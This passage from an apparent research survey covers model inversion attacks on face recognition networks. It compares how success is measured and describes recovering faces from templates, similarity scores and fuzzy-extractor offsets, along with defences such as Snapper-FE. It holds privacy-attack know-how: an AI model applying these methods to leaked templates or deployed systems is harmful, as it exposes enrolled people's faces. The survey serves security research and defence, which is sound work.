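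The attacker also needs to match the target network's cropping. Without the central crop, Plug & Play's accuracy on the 101-layer network fell from 94 to 84 per cent. An attacker who does not know which crop the network uses can try several and compare the results.

### Separating the network's information from the generator's

A failed search through a face generator still produces what looks like a real person, but the wrong one, whereas a failed pixel search produces obvious noise. The sharpness and realism of a generator's image are therefore not evidence of a leak.

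Some details can only have come from the generator. In the Plug & Play experiments, the reconstructions were 1,024 pixels wide, but the target networks took much smaller images, so they could have done little to guide details as fine as individual eyelashes and skin texture. FaceScrub and CelebA photographs show mainly the face, while StyleGAN2's portraits include the whole head, clothes and a background, so the generator had to fill in whatever the private photographs left out.

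For visible features, the fairest comparison is with a generator that does not use the target network. Jia and colleagues measured how often reconstructions made from the label alone had the right value for several attributes.

| Attribute | Generator alone | GMI |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 51% | 74% |
| Moustache | 70% | 88% |
| Blond hair | 64% | 78% |
| Glasses | 78% | 90% |
| Youth | 61% | 70% |

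GMI identified glasses correctly 90 per cent of the time, its highest score, but the generator alone managed 78 per cent, so the target network added 12 points. The network added 23 points for sex, which the generator alone got right about half the time.

The same comparison matters when the attacker starts from a damaged photograph. The generator alone produced a recognisable match for 34 per cent of people when the middle of the face was masked, though the mouth may still have been visible. GMI did so for 78 to 82 per cent, and only the difference comes from the target network.

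These are averages over many people, and an attacker usually has only one face to interpret. Struppek and colleagues note that a network needs to learn only enough features to tell each person from the others. If it recognises someone by a heavy brow and a narrow chin, the search can get those right and leave the nose as it was in the starting face. The generator also tends to change features together if they occurred together in its training photographs, so a search that adds a beard may also make the jaw heavier, even if the target person doesn't have a heavy jaw.

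An attacker can check for such effects by repeating the search from different starting faces and, if possible, with another generator. A nose that changes from run to run probably came from the starting face, but one that stays the same could still come from a bias in the generator. The attacker should therefore also run the search for other people in the network and check whether they all get the same nose.

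## How success is measured and why the figures disagree

Most of the success rates in the previous section are attack accuracies, so they depend on how a second classifier labels the images. Two recent studies suggest that this score can be far too high or far too low. When one team judged a leading attack's images by another method, the attack's success rate fell from 91 to 28 per cent. When another team changed the second classifier, the rate for one network rose from 43 to 90 per cent.

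### The evaluation classifier

Researchers who test an attack have the private photographs, so they can train a second network on them to identify the same people. They run this evaluation classifier on each reconstruction and count the attack as successful if the top prediction is the target person. Many papers also report how often the target is among the top five predictions.

*Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020), which introduced KED-MI, requires the evaluation classifier to be different from the target network. Otherwise the score would mean little, because the search has already changed the image until the target network classifies it as the intended person. The paper's evaluation classifier was trained first on MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and then on the target network's own training photographs. The PLG-MI paper, *Pseudo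 Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, uses the same procedure and describes the classifier as a proxy for a human observer.

Evaluations of attacks that produce larger images usually rely on Inception-v3, a standard image classifier. The copy that Smith and colleagues trained on FaceScrub correctly identifies the person in 96.9 per cent of new photographs. That accuracy may not carry over to reconstructions, because they come from a search for any image that raises the score of a similar network.

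In an extreme example from *SoK*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the 2015 pixel search to make images that look like random noise, and an evaluation classifier assigned them to the intended classes with a confidence above 0.9. The examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. In Jia and colleagues' test, the pixel search scored zero.

### Twenty-seven attacks scored again

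In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) replaced the evaluation classifier with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that also accepts images. They showed it each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the target and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. They told it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and counted a "yes" as a success.

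The evaluation covered 27 setups, each combining an attack, a target network and a generator. One involved dog breeds and the rest involved faces. Judging about 72,000 images cost roughly $21.

One of the setups is the Plug & Play attack on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub. The evaluation classifier accepted 91.39 per cent of the reconstructions and Gemini accepted 28.37 per cent. If Gemini's answers are correct, the classifier passed 94.58 per cent of the true likenesses, but it also passed 90.09 per cent of the false ones. These rates account for the high score. With q for the share of true likenesses, t for the pass rate among them and f for the pass rate among the rest,

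$$\text{attack accuracy} = q\,t + (1-q)\,f = 0.2837 \times 0.9458 + 0.7163 \times 0.9009 \approx 0.914$$

(Ho and colleagues give the share of likenesses that the classifier missed as 5.32 per cent, so 94.58 is probably a misprint for 94.68. With that value, the sum is 91.39 per cent exactly.)

Most of the total comes from the second product, the false likenesses. Passing the classifier also barely changes the chance that an image is a likeness, since about 29 per cent of the images that passed were likenesses, compared with 28 per cent of all the images.

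The table shows this setup and five others. The first three rows are attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, and the last three are attacks on a VGG16 trained on CelebA. "Nguyen and colleagues" refers to their 2023 attack, which uses the logit loss and the imitator networks.

| Attack | Generator's training images | Attack accuracy | Accepted by Gemini | Classifier's pass rate for images Gemini accepted | Classifier's pass rate for images Gemini rejected |
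|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | FFHQ photographs | 91.4% | 28.4% | 94.6% | 90.1% |
| Qiu and colleagues | FFHQ photographs | 95.9% | 34.5% | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Art | 72.5% | 1.6% | 90.9% | 72.2% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA photographs | 98.7% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | CelebA photographs | 90.1% | 79.9% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| KED-MI | FFHQ photographs | 42.5% | 38.1% | 44.3% | 41.3% |

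For PLG-MI, the classifier accepted a slightly larger share of the images that Gemini rejected than of those it accepted. For KED-MI, the classifier and Gemini accepted similar numbers of images, so their overall scores are only four points apart. This is mostly a coincidence, because Gemini accepted only about 40 per cent of the images that the classifier accepted.

The choice of score also changes which attack looks best. PLG-MI beats Nguyen and colleagues' attack by almost nine points on attack accuracy but trails it by six points on Gemini's evaluation. In each of the 27 setups, Gemini accepted fewer than 80 per cent of the reconstructions.

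The most striking disagreement is over the generator trained on art. The classifier accepted 72.5 per cent of its faces, while Gemini accepted 1.56 per cent. Part of this gap may be due to style, because Gemini was not told to allow for faces that look painted. Qiu and colleagues had reported an attack accuracy of 95 per cent for the same combination, so even two runs with the standard score can differ considerably.

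### Why wrong faces pass

The classifier rejects almost all ordinary photographs of the wrong person. As a control, Ho and colleagues took FFHQ photographs of people who are not in FaceScrub and gave each one a random FaceScrub name. Inception-v3's prediction matched the name for 0.94 per cent of these photographs and 89.04 per cent of the wrong-looking reconstructions. On CelebA, another evaluation classifier accepted none of the ordinary photographs and 97.55 per cent of the wrong-looking reconstructions.

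Ho and colleagues conclude that many of these reconstructions are "Type I" adversarial examples, which look like a different person but keep the same label.

This explains why the target network accepts the images. The evaluation classifier has different weights and was not used in the search, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) offers a reason why the images fool it too. Photographs contain patterns that people cannot see but that help to predict the label. Two networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data tend to learn some of the same patterns, so an image that exploits them in one network often works on the other. The overlap should be even greater in model inversion, where both networks learn the same task from the same photographs.

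A different design for the evaluation classifier helps only a little. When Ho and colleagues used MaxViT, which is built very differently from Inception-v3, it still accepted 73.95 per cent of the wrong-looking reconstructions. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) warns that attack accuracy depends heavily on how similar the target and evaluation classifiers are, including how they were trained.

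Hidden patterns may not fully explain the disagreement, though, because the evaluation classifier and Gemini perform different tasks. The classifier has to choose the best match among 530 people, with no option for "none of them". Suppose a reconstruction has the target's hair, jaw and skin tone but the wrong eyes and nose. It may still resemble the target more than it does any of the other 529 people, so both results would be correct if the classifier chose the target and Gemini judged the face to be someone else's.

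The control cannot rule this out, because its wrong faces were given random names and usually looked nothing like the people named. A better control would use real lookalikes. If the classifier also accepted most of those, many of the "false positives" would be partial likenesses, which still reveal something about the target person.

### Testing the language model

Gemini's answers can also be wrong. When given two real photographs of the same person, it correctly matched 93.84 per cent of pairs from FaceScrub and 94.88 per cent from CelebA. When the photographs showed different people, it wrongly matched 4.41 per cent of pairs from FaceScrub and 8.25 per cent from CelebA. The 28 per cent it accepted from the Plug & Play attack is therefore well above its error rate on real photographs of different people.

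The results were also fairly stable. With other reference photographs, the average for the same setup was 27.9 per cent. The newer Gemini 2.5 accepted 29.1 per cent, though two versions of Gemini could easily share the same bias. Rewording the question made more difference, with a standard deviation of about three points.

Language models are less consistent when choosing between similar faces. Wen and colleagues showed GPT-4o a real photograph and six reconstructions, and asked it five times which reconstruction was most similar. All five answers agreed for only 333 of 1,000 photographs when the reconstructions came from GMI, and for only 205 when they came from PLG-MI. Choosing is harder than answering yes or no because all six images are attempts at the same person.

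To test Gemini on reconstructions, Ho and colleagues asked four people to judge each of 300 images from ten setups. They kept the 215 on which at least three people agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16 per cent of the images people had called likenesses, so it was not too strict on these synthetic faces. It also accepted 22.88 per cent of the images people had rejected, a much higher error rate than on real photographs.

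An error rate this high would matter a great deal for the Plug & Play figure. If Gemini accepts a share g of all images, the true share of likenesses is

$$q = \frac{g - f}{t - f}$$

where t and f are now Gemini's own pass rates for true and false likenesses. With the rates from real FaceScrub photographs, 28.37 per cent becomes 27 per cent. With those from the human-labelled reconstructions, it becomes 8 per cent. The second set of rates cannot apply everywhere, because Gemini accepted only 1.56 per cent of the faces from the art generator, far fewer than 22.88 per cent. Still, the calculation shows how uncertain the figure of 28 per cent is.

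The human labels are not very reliable either. Three or more of the four people agreed on 72 per cent of the images, but random yes-or-no answers would produce that much agreement on 62.5 per cent. The labels must contain some information, since Gemini accepted four times as many of the images that people called likenesses as of the ones they rejected. But many reconstructions are evidently hard for people to judge, and removing the disputed ones made the test easier for Gemini.

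Ho and colleagues report a separate comparison with human judgement, in which Gemini again had a lower false-positive rate than the evaluation classifier, 15.13 per cent against 43.70 per cent. But the classifier's rate was only about half what it was in the Plug & Play setup, where Gemini's answers were treated as correct.

*Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* gives some evidence that Gemini can be too strict. The researchers trained four vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, to name the people in FaceScrub. They then used a face generator to attack the models and scored the results in three ways. Human raters answered the same yes-or-no question as Gemini and also saw four real photographs.

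| Target model | Attack accuracy | Accepted by Gemini | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 38% | 61% | 57% |
| InternVL2.5 | 25% | 55% | 53% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 15% | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13% | 32% | 54% |

For Qwen2.5-VL, Gemini accepted far fewer images than people did, but the evaluation classifier was the strictest of the three for every model, the opposite of what Ho and colleagues found. This result fits their explanation of the false positives. A vision-language model has a different design from an image classifier and writes out names instead of choosing from a fixed list, so the two probably share fewer hidden patterns. Images found by searching on one would then be less likely to fool the other.

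However, the human figures differ by only four points across models for which Gemini's figures differ by 29. When the researchers repeated the test with dog breeds, people again accepted 55 per cent. People who guess will say "yes" about half the time, and the study does not report how often its participants accepted the wrong person. The human figures are therefore weak evidence that Gemini is too strict.

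### An evaluation classifier with adversarial training

Smith and colleagues used adversarial training on a second Inception-v3 evaluation classifier, with image alterations of up to about 8 brightness levels out of 255, so that it would rely less on patterns that people cannot see. It correctly identified 93.3 per cent of new FaceScrub photographs, slightly fewer than the standard classifier.

They then scored the same saved images with both classifiers. The table shows the results for the standard Plug & Play attack on three copies of ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub. The last column is a distance between the reconstructions and the real photographs, where lower means more alike.

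| Training of the target network | Standard classifier | Adversarially trained classifier | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarial, alterations up to 2.5 levels | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial, alterations up to 8 levels | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

The ordinary network appears about twice as leaky as the last network when measured with the standard classifier, but about half as leaky when measured with the adversarially trained one. The images are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the measurement.

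This result is compatible with Ho and colleagues' finding. Suppose an image can contain two kinds of evidence about who it shows: visible features, such as the shape of the nose, and hidden patterns. The standard classifier uses both, and the adversarially trained one relies mostly on the visible features. A real photograph contains both kinds of evidence, so both classifiers do well on it.

A search on an ordinary network can put many hidden patterns into the image while getting the visible face only partly right, so the standard classifier scores the image too highly. Ho and colleagues studied ordinary networks, none of them adversarially trained. On the same design, ResNet-152, they found an attack accuracy of 87 per cent but a Gemini score of 30 per cent. Smith and colleagues' new classifier also lowered the ordinary network's score, but by less.

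A search on an adversarially trained network can exploit few patterns that people can't see, so it has to change the visible face. The result may be a good likeness but score too low because it lacks the patterns the standard classifier relies on. The standard score can therefore overstate or understate the leak, depending on the network.

The CelebA results fit this explanation less well. The score of the most strongly trained network rose from 26.6 to 73.4 per cent, as expected, but the ordinary network's score also rose slightly, from 45.9 to 51.8 per cent, when it should have fallen.

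The 90 per cent figure may be too high as well. If two ordinary networks learn similar features from the same photographs, two adversarially trained ones probably do too, so the new classifier may score images too highly when they come from networks trained the way it was. Smith and colleagues treat neither classifier as correct and take the disagreement as a measure of how much the score depends on the choice of classifier. An obvious next step would be to have Gemini or a panel of people judge these particular reconstructions.

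The FaceNet distances suggest an answer somewhere in between. By this measure, the last network's reconstructions are slightly farther from the real photographs than the ordinary network's. In the same experiments, another network, trained with a defence called BiDO, had a similar distance of 0.832 and a standard score of 75 per cent. The 43 per cent therefore looks too low, but the distances do not support the idea that the last network leaks twice as much as the ordinary one.

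### Feature distance

A feature distance measures how far a reconstruction is from the target person's photographs in the internal numbers of some network. If f(x) is the list of numbers that the network produces just before its last layer, the usual definition is

$$\delta(x) = \min_i \lVert f(x) - f(x_i) \rVert$$

where the x_i are the private photographs of the target person. *MIBench* averages this over the reconstructions and calculates it with two networks, the evaluation classifier and FaceNet, a face recognition network that someone else has already trained.

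Unlike attack accuracy, the distance gives a nearly right face a better score than a completely wrong one, even if a classifier would reject both. But the distance calculated with the evaluation classifier has the same weakness as attack accuracy, because it uses the same learned features. FaceNet is more independent because it was not trained to classify these particular people. It still had ordinary training, so hidden patterns may affect it too.

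*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* provides a reference point for FaceNet distances. In one experiment, the researchers randomly shuffled the names on the training photographs, so that each name belonged to a mixture of people and there was no single face to recover. The distance was 1.249, compared with 0.768 for a network trained on the correct names, and a second network design gave almost the same two values. A distance near 1.25 therefore indicates a failed attack. However, an average of 0.77 does not guarantee a recognisable face, since Gemini accepted only about 30 per cent of the reconstructions for that kind of network.

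The choice of network used to measure feature distance can change the ranking. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, the images from Qwen2.5-VL were closer to the real photographs than those from MiniGPT-v2 when measured with the evaluation classifier (150 against 161), but farther away when measured with FaceNet (1.13 against 0.90). Gemini's ranking matched FaceNet's. Wen and colleagues criticise feature distances for this reason. The two networks' scales are also unrelated, so a distance of 150 can be interpreted only by comparing it with others from the same classifier.

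Comparing pixels directly avoids the choice of network but causes a worse problem. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, a pixel search with smoothing had a mean squared error of 0.041 from the nearest private photograph, and GMI had 0.088. The pixel search scored much better, even though only GMI's images look like faces. This happens because a blurry grey picture is never very far from any photograph, while a sharp face with its eyes a few pixels out of place has errors along every edge.

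GMI correctly gets the better (lower) Fréchet Inception Distance in this test, 93 against 370. But this metric compares whole sets of images and doesn't check identity, so a set of realistic faces attached to the wrong names could still score well. The papers on KED-MI and PLG-MI calculate it only on reconstructions that the evaluation classifier has accepted, so an attack that usually fails can still get a good score from its few successes.

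### Human judgement

People are the natural judges of whether a face is recognisable, but their judgements depend on the task they are given. The user study in *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* found that people preferred higher-quality images even when those images had lower attack accuracy. The paper concludes that image quality matters more once accuracy is high enough. This conclusion is doubtful for measuring a leak, because the quality can come entirely from the generator.

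A yes-or-no question is more relevant, but people differ in how much resemblance they require to say "yes". To interpret their answers, researchers need to know how often the same people accept two real photographs of one person as a match, and how often they accept photographs of two different people.

In a line-up like the one in the 2015 study, the success rate from guessing is known. But a line-up measures only whether the reconstruction looks more like the target than like the other people shown. A partial likeness can therefore be enough, as it can for a classifier that has to pick one of 530 names.

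For an attack that uses a generator, researchers could test people with a line-up of lookalikes and include some tasks that show faces from the generator alone. The difference between the two success rates would be due to the target network. Researchers could also check Gemini and both kinds of evaluation classifier against the same human answers.

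## Networks that output a template instead of a name

Most deployed face recognition networks output a template, often a list of 512 numbers, rather than a score for each named person that an attacker could raise. To recover a face, an attacker has to obtain a template and search for an image that produces it.

### Why deployed systems compare templates

A network with one output per person can recognise only the people in its training set, so a company using one to control its doors would have to retrain it for every new employee. *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution. The developer trains the network with a final layer that sorts faces by name, then discards that layer and keeps the part that produces templates. To enrol someone, the system computes a template from a photograph and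 stores it. Later it computes another from a new photograph and accepts the person if the two templates are close enough.

Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025), in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, built a system of this kind with FaceNet. They scaled every template to length 1 and accepted two photographs as the same person if their templates were less than 1.1027 apart. On CelebA, 91.1 per cent of same-person pairs passed, and so did 0.6 per cent of pairs of different people. For templates a and b of length 1, with an angle θ between them,

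$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

so this threshold is the same as a cosine of 0.39, or an angle of 67 degrees.

Data-protection law also favours storing templates over raw images. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) cites Chinese rules that forbid storing raw face images unless the person separately consents or the law requires it.

### The loss for a template

Let f(x) be the template of the current image x, and t the template the attacker wants to match. A common inversion loss is

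$$L(x) = 1 - \cos\theta = 1 - \frac{f(x) \cdot t}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

Some attacks use the squared distance between the templates, which is exactly twice this loss when both have length 1. The rest of the loop is unchanged. The backward pass starts at the template instead of the confidences, with

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = -\frac{1}{\lVert f \rVert}\left(\frac{t}{\lVert t \rVert} - \cos\theta\, \frac{f}{\lVert f \rVert}\right)$$

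and continues through the layers to the pixels.

The length of this starting gradient is sin θ / ‖f‖. It fades only as the template's direction approaches the target's, whereas a confidence gradient fades as soon as the target person scores well above everyone else. At 67 degrees, where Prabhakar and colleagues' system would already accept the face, sin θ is still 0.92.

A template also constrains the target image much more than a name does, because the image has to match hundreds of numbers at once. More than one image can still match the template, so the attacker needs an image prior or a generator here too.

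### Whose face is at risk

The attack exposes the person the template belongs to, who need not have been in the training set. Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020) tested this on ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network. They recovered the faces of 100 people from its training data and 100 from another collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), after removing anyone who seemed to be in both. Their attack used the network's templates but not its weights. At each step, it tried adding a batch of different soft grey blobs to an image, one per copy, and kept the blob that brought the image's template closest to the target.

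The recovered faces had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original templates for people in the training set and 0.90 for the others. The averages measured with FaceNet, which was not used in the search, were 0.42 and 0.45. There is no sign that training on a person made their face easier to recover, and the small gap between the groups means little because their photographs came from different collections. The scores were lower with FaceNet because the search had adapted to the network under attack, which is a common problem.

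The 2015 attack needed only the network's weights. When a network outputs templates, its weights contain no information about people who enrolled after training, so an attacker also needs the template database to recover their faces. A leaked database is therefore more dangerous than it looks, because it exposes customers and employees who never contributed a photograph to any training set.

### The final training layer

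The discarded layer holds something very similar to a template for each person in the training set. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, scale both the template and each person's list of final-layer weights to length 1. The logit for person j is then

$$S_j = s \cos\theta_j$$

where θ_j is the angle between the template and that person's weights w_j, and s is a fixed scale of 64. Training also adds a margin of 0.5 radians to the correct person's angle, which forces photographs of one person to lie closer together. The formula shows that maximising a logit on such a network *is* template inversion, with w_c as the target template.

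A person's weights are also a good target because they describe the person better than a typical photograph does. Deng and colleagues measured an average angle of 14 degrees between a person's weights and the average template of that person's training photographs, while a single training photograph was 38 degrees from that average. Much of the weights' closeness to the average comes from the margin used in training. In a network trained without it, the weights were 44 degrees away.

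Developers have a practical reason to drop the layer, which is its size. Deng and colleagues' largest training set for public release had about 85,000 people. At 512 weights per person, the layer has 43.5 million weights and takes up 174 megabytes at standard precision, more than the 160 megabytes of the smaller of their two template networks.

Without the layer, an attacker has no list of people to target. They could compute a template for a particular person in the training set from a photograph, but then they would already have the face. Huang and colleagues tried to recover training faces anyway, using the averages stored in the network's batch-normalisation layers to train a small classifier that judges whether a face was in the training set. On one network, the classifier was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They then searched a face generator for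 images that the classifier accepted, though this method doesn't let an attacker choose whose face is recovered.

To score the results, the researchers put the missing layer back, noted which person it assigned to each face, and checked whether a separate classifier agreed. It agreed on 10 per cent of faces, compared with 25 per cent for the Plug & Play attack with the layer in place. The 10 per cent is weak evidence of a leak, because the generated faces already scored 7.3 per cent before the optimisation. The published procedure also ends by looking up the closest private training photographs, which a real attacker could not do. Removing the layer seems to protect people in the training set effectively and with almost no drawback, but it does not protect people who enrol later.

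### From a search to a single pass

Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler, in *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks* (2016), ran the gradient search from a template. They found that it could produce consistent, realistic faces if a guiding image helped to steer it. In outline, the search minimises

$$\lVert f(x) - t \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x, g)$$

where g is the guiding image and R keeps the result from straying too far from it. The guide supplies the general arrangement of a face, which the gradient alone does not. It can also leave its own features behind. When Razzhigaev and colleagues started their 2020 search from a stranger's face, the result took on the target's facial traits but kept the stranger's head shape.

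Zhmoginov and Sandler then trained a second network to do the search's work in one pass. This inverter, h, takes a template and returns an image, and training adjusts its weights to minimise the average of

$$\lVert f(h(t)) - t \rVert^2$$

over many templates. They compared the final values of the loss to see how much accuracy the shortcut cost. The expensive optimisation now happens once, after which each new face takes a fraction of a second. That matters to someone holding a million leaked templates.

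Most later methods keep the trained inverter but have it output a latent code for a ready-made face generator. The attacker runs public photographs through the recognition network to get pairs of faces and templates, then trains a small mapping network on them. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares the generated face with the original using four losses, which cover pixels, identity, general appearance and facial attributes. A further network penalises latent codes that the generator would not normally receive. Training needs gradients from some face recognition network, but an attacker who lacks the original's weights can use a substitute. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which forms an image by removing noise in steps.

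Dai and colleagues also predict descriptive facial attributes, such as eye shape and lip fullness, and feed them to the mapping network to sharpen detail. But during an attack they predict these attributes from the template, so the attributes cannot add any information about the person that the template doesn't already contain.

Shen, Gan and Xia's method generates the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth separately, then assembles them into a face. In their survey, 85 per cent of participants judged its faces closer to the originals than those from earlier methods, though this does not mean they could have recognised anyone.

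An inverter normally works only for the network it was trained on, because the 512 numbers in a template mean different things in different networks. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where an attacker has templates but doesn't know which network produced them. It sorts recognition networks into five groups by how their templates are distributed, trains one mapping network for each group, and blends the five outputs according to which group a template seems to come from. On seven kinds of template absent from training, this raised the acceptance rate by an average of 40 per cent over earlier methods. The grouping can't fully explain the improvement, because two networks in the same group could still represent the same face by quite different numbers.

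### Attacks that need only similarity scores

Some systems never release a template but do report how similar a submitted photograph is to an enrolled person. This can be enough. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, describe each candidate face by 1,024 numbers, c, which say how much of each of 1,024 standard patterns to add to an average face. At each step they pick a random direction u, submit the faces at c + u and c − u, and move towards the one with the higher score:

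$$c \leftarrow c + \eta\, k\, \frac{S(c+u) - S(c-u)}{2\sigma}\, u$$

Here S is the similarity score, k is 1,024, and σ sets the typical size of the random change. Recovering a face takes about 20,000 steps, or 40,000 queries. The 2015 attack on AT&T's small grey photographs would have used about as many queries for two gradients.

The test replaced one photograph in each matching pair of LFW, a standard recognition benchmark, with a recovered face. With ArcFace as the target, ArcFace's accuracy was 99.78 per cent, against 99.83 per cent with real photographs, and FaceNet's was 92.23 per cent, against 99.18. These figures slightly overstate the attack's success, because half the pairs show different people and contain no recovered faces. An overall accuracy of 92 per cent means that FaceNet matched roughly 85 per cent of the recovered faces. Running the search for longer kept raising the ArcFace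 score, but FaceNet's levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000 steps.

The recovered faces are in colour, but in the 2020 experiments, removing the colour from a photograph hardly changed its ArcFace template. Much of the skin and hair colour therefore probably comes from the standard patterns, which the researchers derived from public photographs.

An attack called Bob, which Kim and colleagues published in 2024, needs only 99 queries, and the attacker can fix all of them in advance. The attacker prepares 99 faces whose templates a_1, …, a_99, computed on a local network, are nearly at right angles to one another. If the system's scores are cosines s_1, …, s_99, the hidden template is roughly

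$$t \approx \sum_{i=1}^{99} s_i\, a_i$$

and a trained inverter turns the result into a face. Ninety-nine scores cannot fix 512 numbers. For a template in a random direction, the estimate would have a cosine of about √(99/512), or 0.44, with the true one. That is still above the 0.39 at which Prabhakar and colleagues' FaceNet system accepts a match.

### Face recognisers against general image encoders

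Many companies use networks that also turn images into lists of numbers but were never trained to recognise people. CLIP matches pictures to text, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn general visual features from unlabelled images, and SSCD finds copies of a picture. In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (April 2026), George, Yeh and colleagues tried to recover CelebA faces from the outputs of these networks and of ArcFace. They used four attacks: Bob; Vec2Face, a trained generator; ALSUV, which searches through StyleGAN2; and DiffMI, which searches through a diffusion model. They then used ArcFace and another recogniser, AdaFace, to check whether each result matched the original photograph.

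Between 67 and 100 per cent of the faces recovered from ArcFace templates passed, depending on the attack. The paper's text gives the same range for AdaFace, but its results for individual attacks include AdaFace only as a judge. DiffMI's success rate on the general encoders was at or near zero, and the other attacks did little better.

| Encoder | Bob | Vec2Face | ALSUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
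| DINOv2 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| DINOv3 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| SSCD | 9.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

The pass mark was low, at a cosine of about 0.11, or an angle of 84 degrees. By comparison, Deng and colleagues found that an ordinary LFW photograph is 28 degrees from the person's average template. Two random directions in 512 dimensions would pass about 1 per cent of the time, and templates of real strangers probably more often. The low success rates in the table may therefore be mostly chance, and the high ArcFace rates do not guarantee a good likeness. ArcFace also provided one of the two tests of faces recovered from its own templates.

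Bob's low scores on the general encoders are also weak evidence, because George and colleagues reused an inverter built for ArcFace templates. Vec2Face failed as well, and it is a fairer test because they trained a new version for each encoder.

A separate experiment by George and colleagues suggests that an attacker can recover little from the general encoders because they record little about identity. The experiment trained simple classifiers to tell from two outputs whether the photographs showed the same person, allowing about one false match in 10,000. On CelebA, the classifiers accepted 94 per cent of same-person pairs for ArcFace, at most 20 per cent for CLIP and under 10 per cent for the other three. A face recogniser cannot be protected in the same way, because its templates must distinguish people to be useful.

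### Protecting stored templates

Websites store passwords as hashes, scrambled values that nobody can practically reverse. Ordinary hashing doesn't work for templates because two photographs of the same person produce slightly different templates, whose hashes would be completely different. Encrypting the database helps only if the thief doesn't also get the key.

A fuzzy extractor is a form of hashing that tolerates small differences. Suppose a template is the single number 3.2. One scheme, Facial-FE, rounds it to the nearest point on a grid, here 3, and stores the offset, −0.2, along with a hash of the template. If a later photograph gives 3.4, the system adds the offset to get 3.2, rounds to 3, then subtracts the offset to recover exactly 3.2, so the hashes match. Real versions use grids in 8 or 24 dimensions.

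The offset is the weak point. In the eight-dimensional version, most of the grid point's coordinates are zero, so the offset is nearly the template with its sign reversed. Prabhakar and colleagues trained a diffusion model to turn offsets into faces and tested it on people outside its training set. By FaceNet's threshold, between 61 and 99.8 per cent of the generated faces matched, depending on the version and the photographs. Adding a random grid point cut Bob's success rate to 0.8 per cent but barely affected the new attack. Another scheme, based on random grids, could be broken with simple algebra, which recovered the exact template from two enrolments of the same photograph in all 1,000 tests.

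Their replacement, Snapper-FE, stores no offset. It cuts the template into 21 blocks, rounds each to a grid point and stores only the hashes of those points. At least four blocks have to match. Against it, the diffusion attack succeeded about 1 per cent of the time or less, no better than guessing. Recognition became less accurate. On CelebA the system accepted the right person 83.5 per cent of the time instead of 91.1, and a wrong one 4.0 per cent of the time instead of 0.6. Taking a majority vote over several photographs raised the first rate to over 92 per cent and lowered the second to under 2 per cent.

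The 4 per cent points to a possible weakness. If one stranger in 25 matches at least four blocks out of 21, the average block matches a stranger at least

$$0.04 \times \frac{4}{21} \approx 0.8\%$$

of the time. A thief with the stored hashes and their keys could hash the blocks of many public faces, note which ones match, and piece together an approximate template. None of the inversion attacks in the comparison works this way. The security proof assumes that each block is far harder to guess, with odds of less than one in a billion for hashes of the length used, and Prabhakar and colleagues leave measuring this on real faces to later work.

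Other schemes transform the template with settings specific to each user. *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (2026) examines how to make one of them, PolyProtect, harder to invert. The strongest option commonly discussed is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compare templates without decrypting them. This protects the database, but the system still has to return a result. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) uses those results to attack encrypted templates. It first rebuilds the template from similarity scores, or even from acceptances and rejections alone, and then turns it into a face.

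## Whether the result is a training photograph, a likeness or an average

Researchers disagree about whether model inversion recovers training data, sometimes within the same group. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) says that inverted images resemble the training images but are not samples from the training set. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) credits the 2015 attack with reconstructing training samples, though only from classifiers with a few samples per class. The difference matters because a likeness shows only what someone looks like, while a copied photograph can also show where they were, what they were wearing and who was with them.

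### The class-average objection

Shokri and colleagues argue that inversion returns only an average of a class, and that a face network's averages are recognisable because each class is a single person. The resemblance is therefore not evidence that the attack has found any particular photograph. They add that an attacker can't use inversion to learn whether a given photograph was in the training set, because inversion works the same way whether or not the photograph was included.

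They also point out that the images of the digit 1 in a standard collection of handwritten digits look much alike, so any recovered "1" will resemble all of them, including those the network never saw. The AT&T photographs have the same problem because each person sat for ten similar portraits. A good reconstruction will resemble all ten, although the network trained on only seven.

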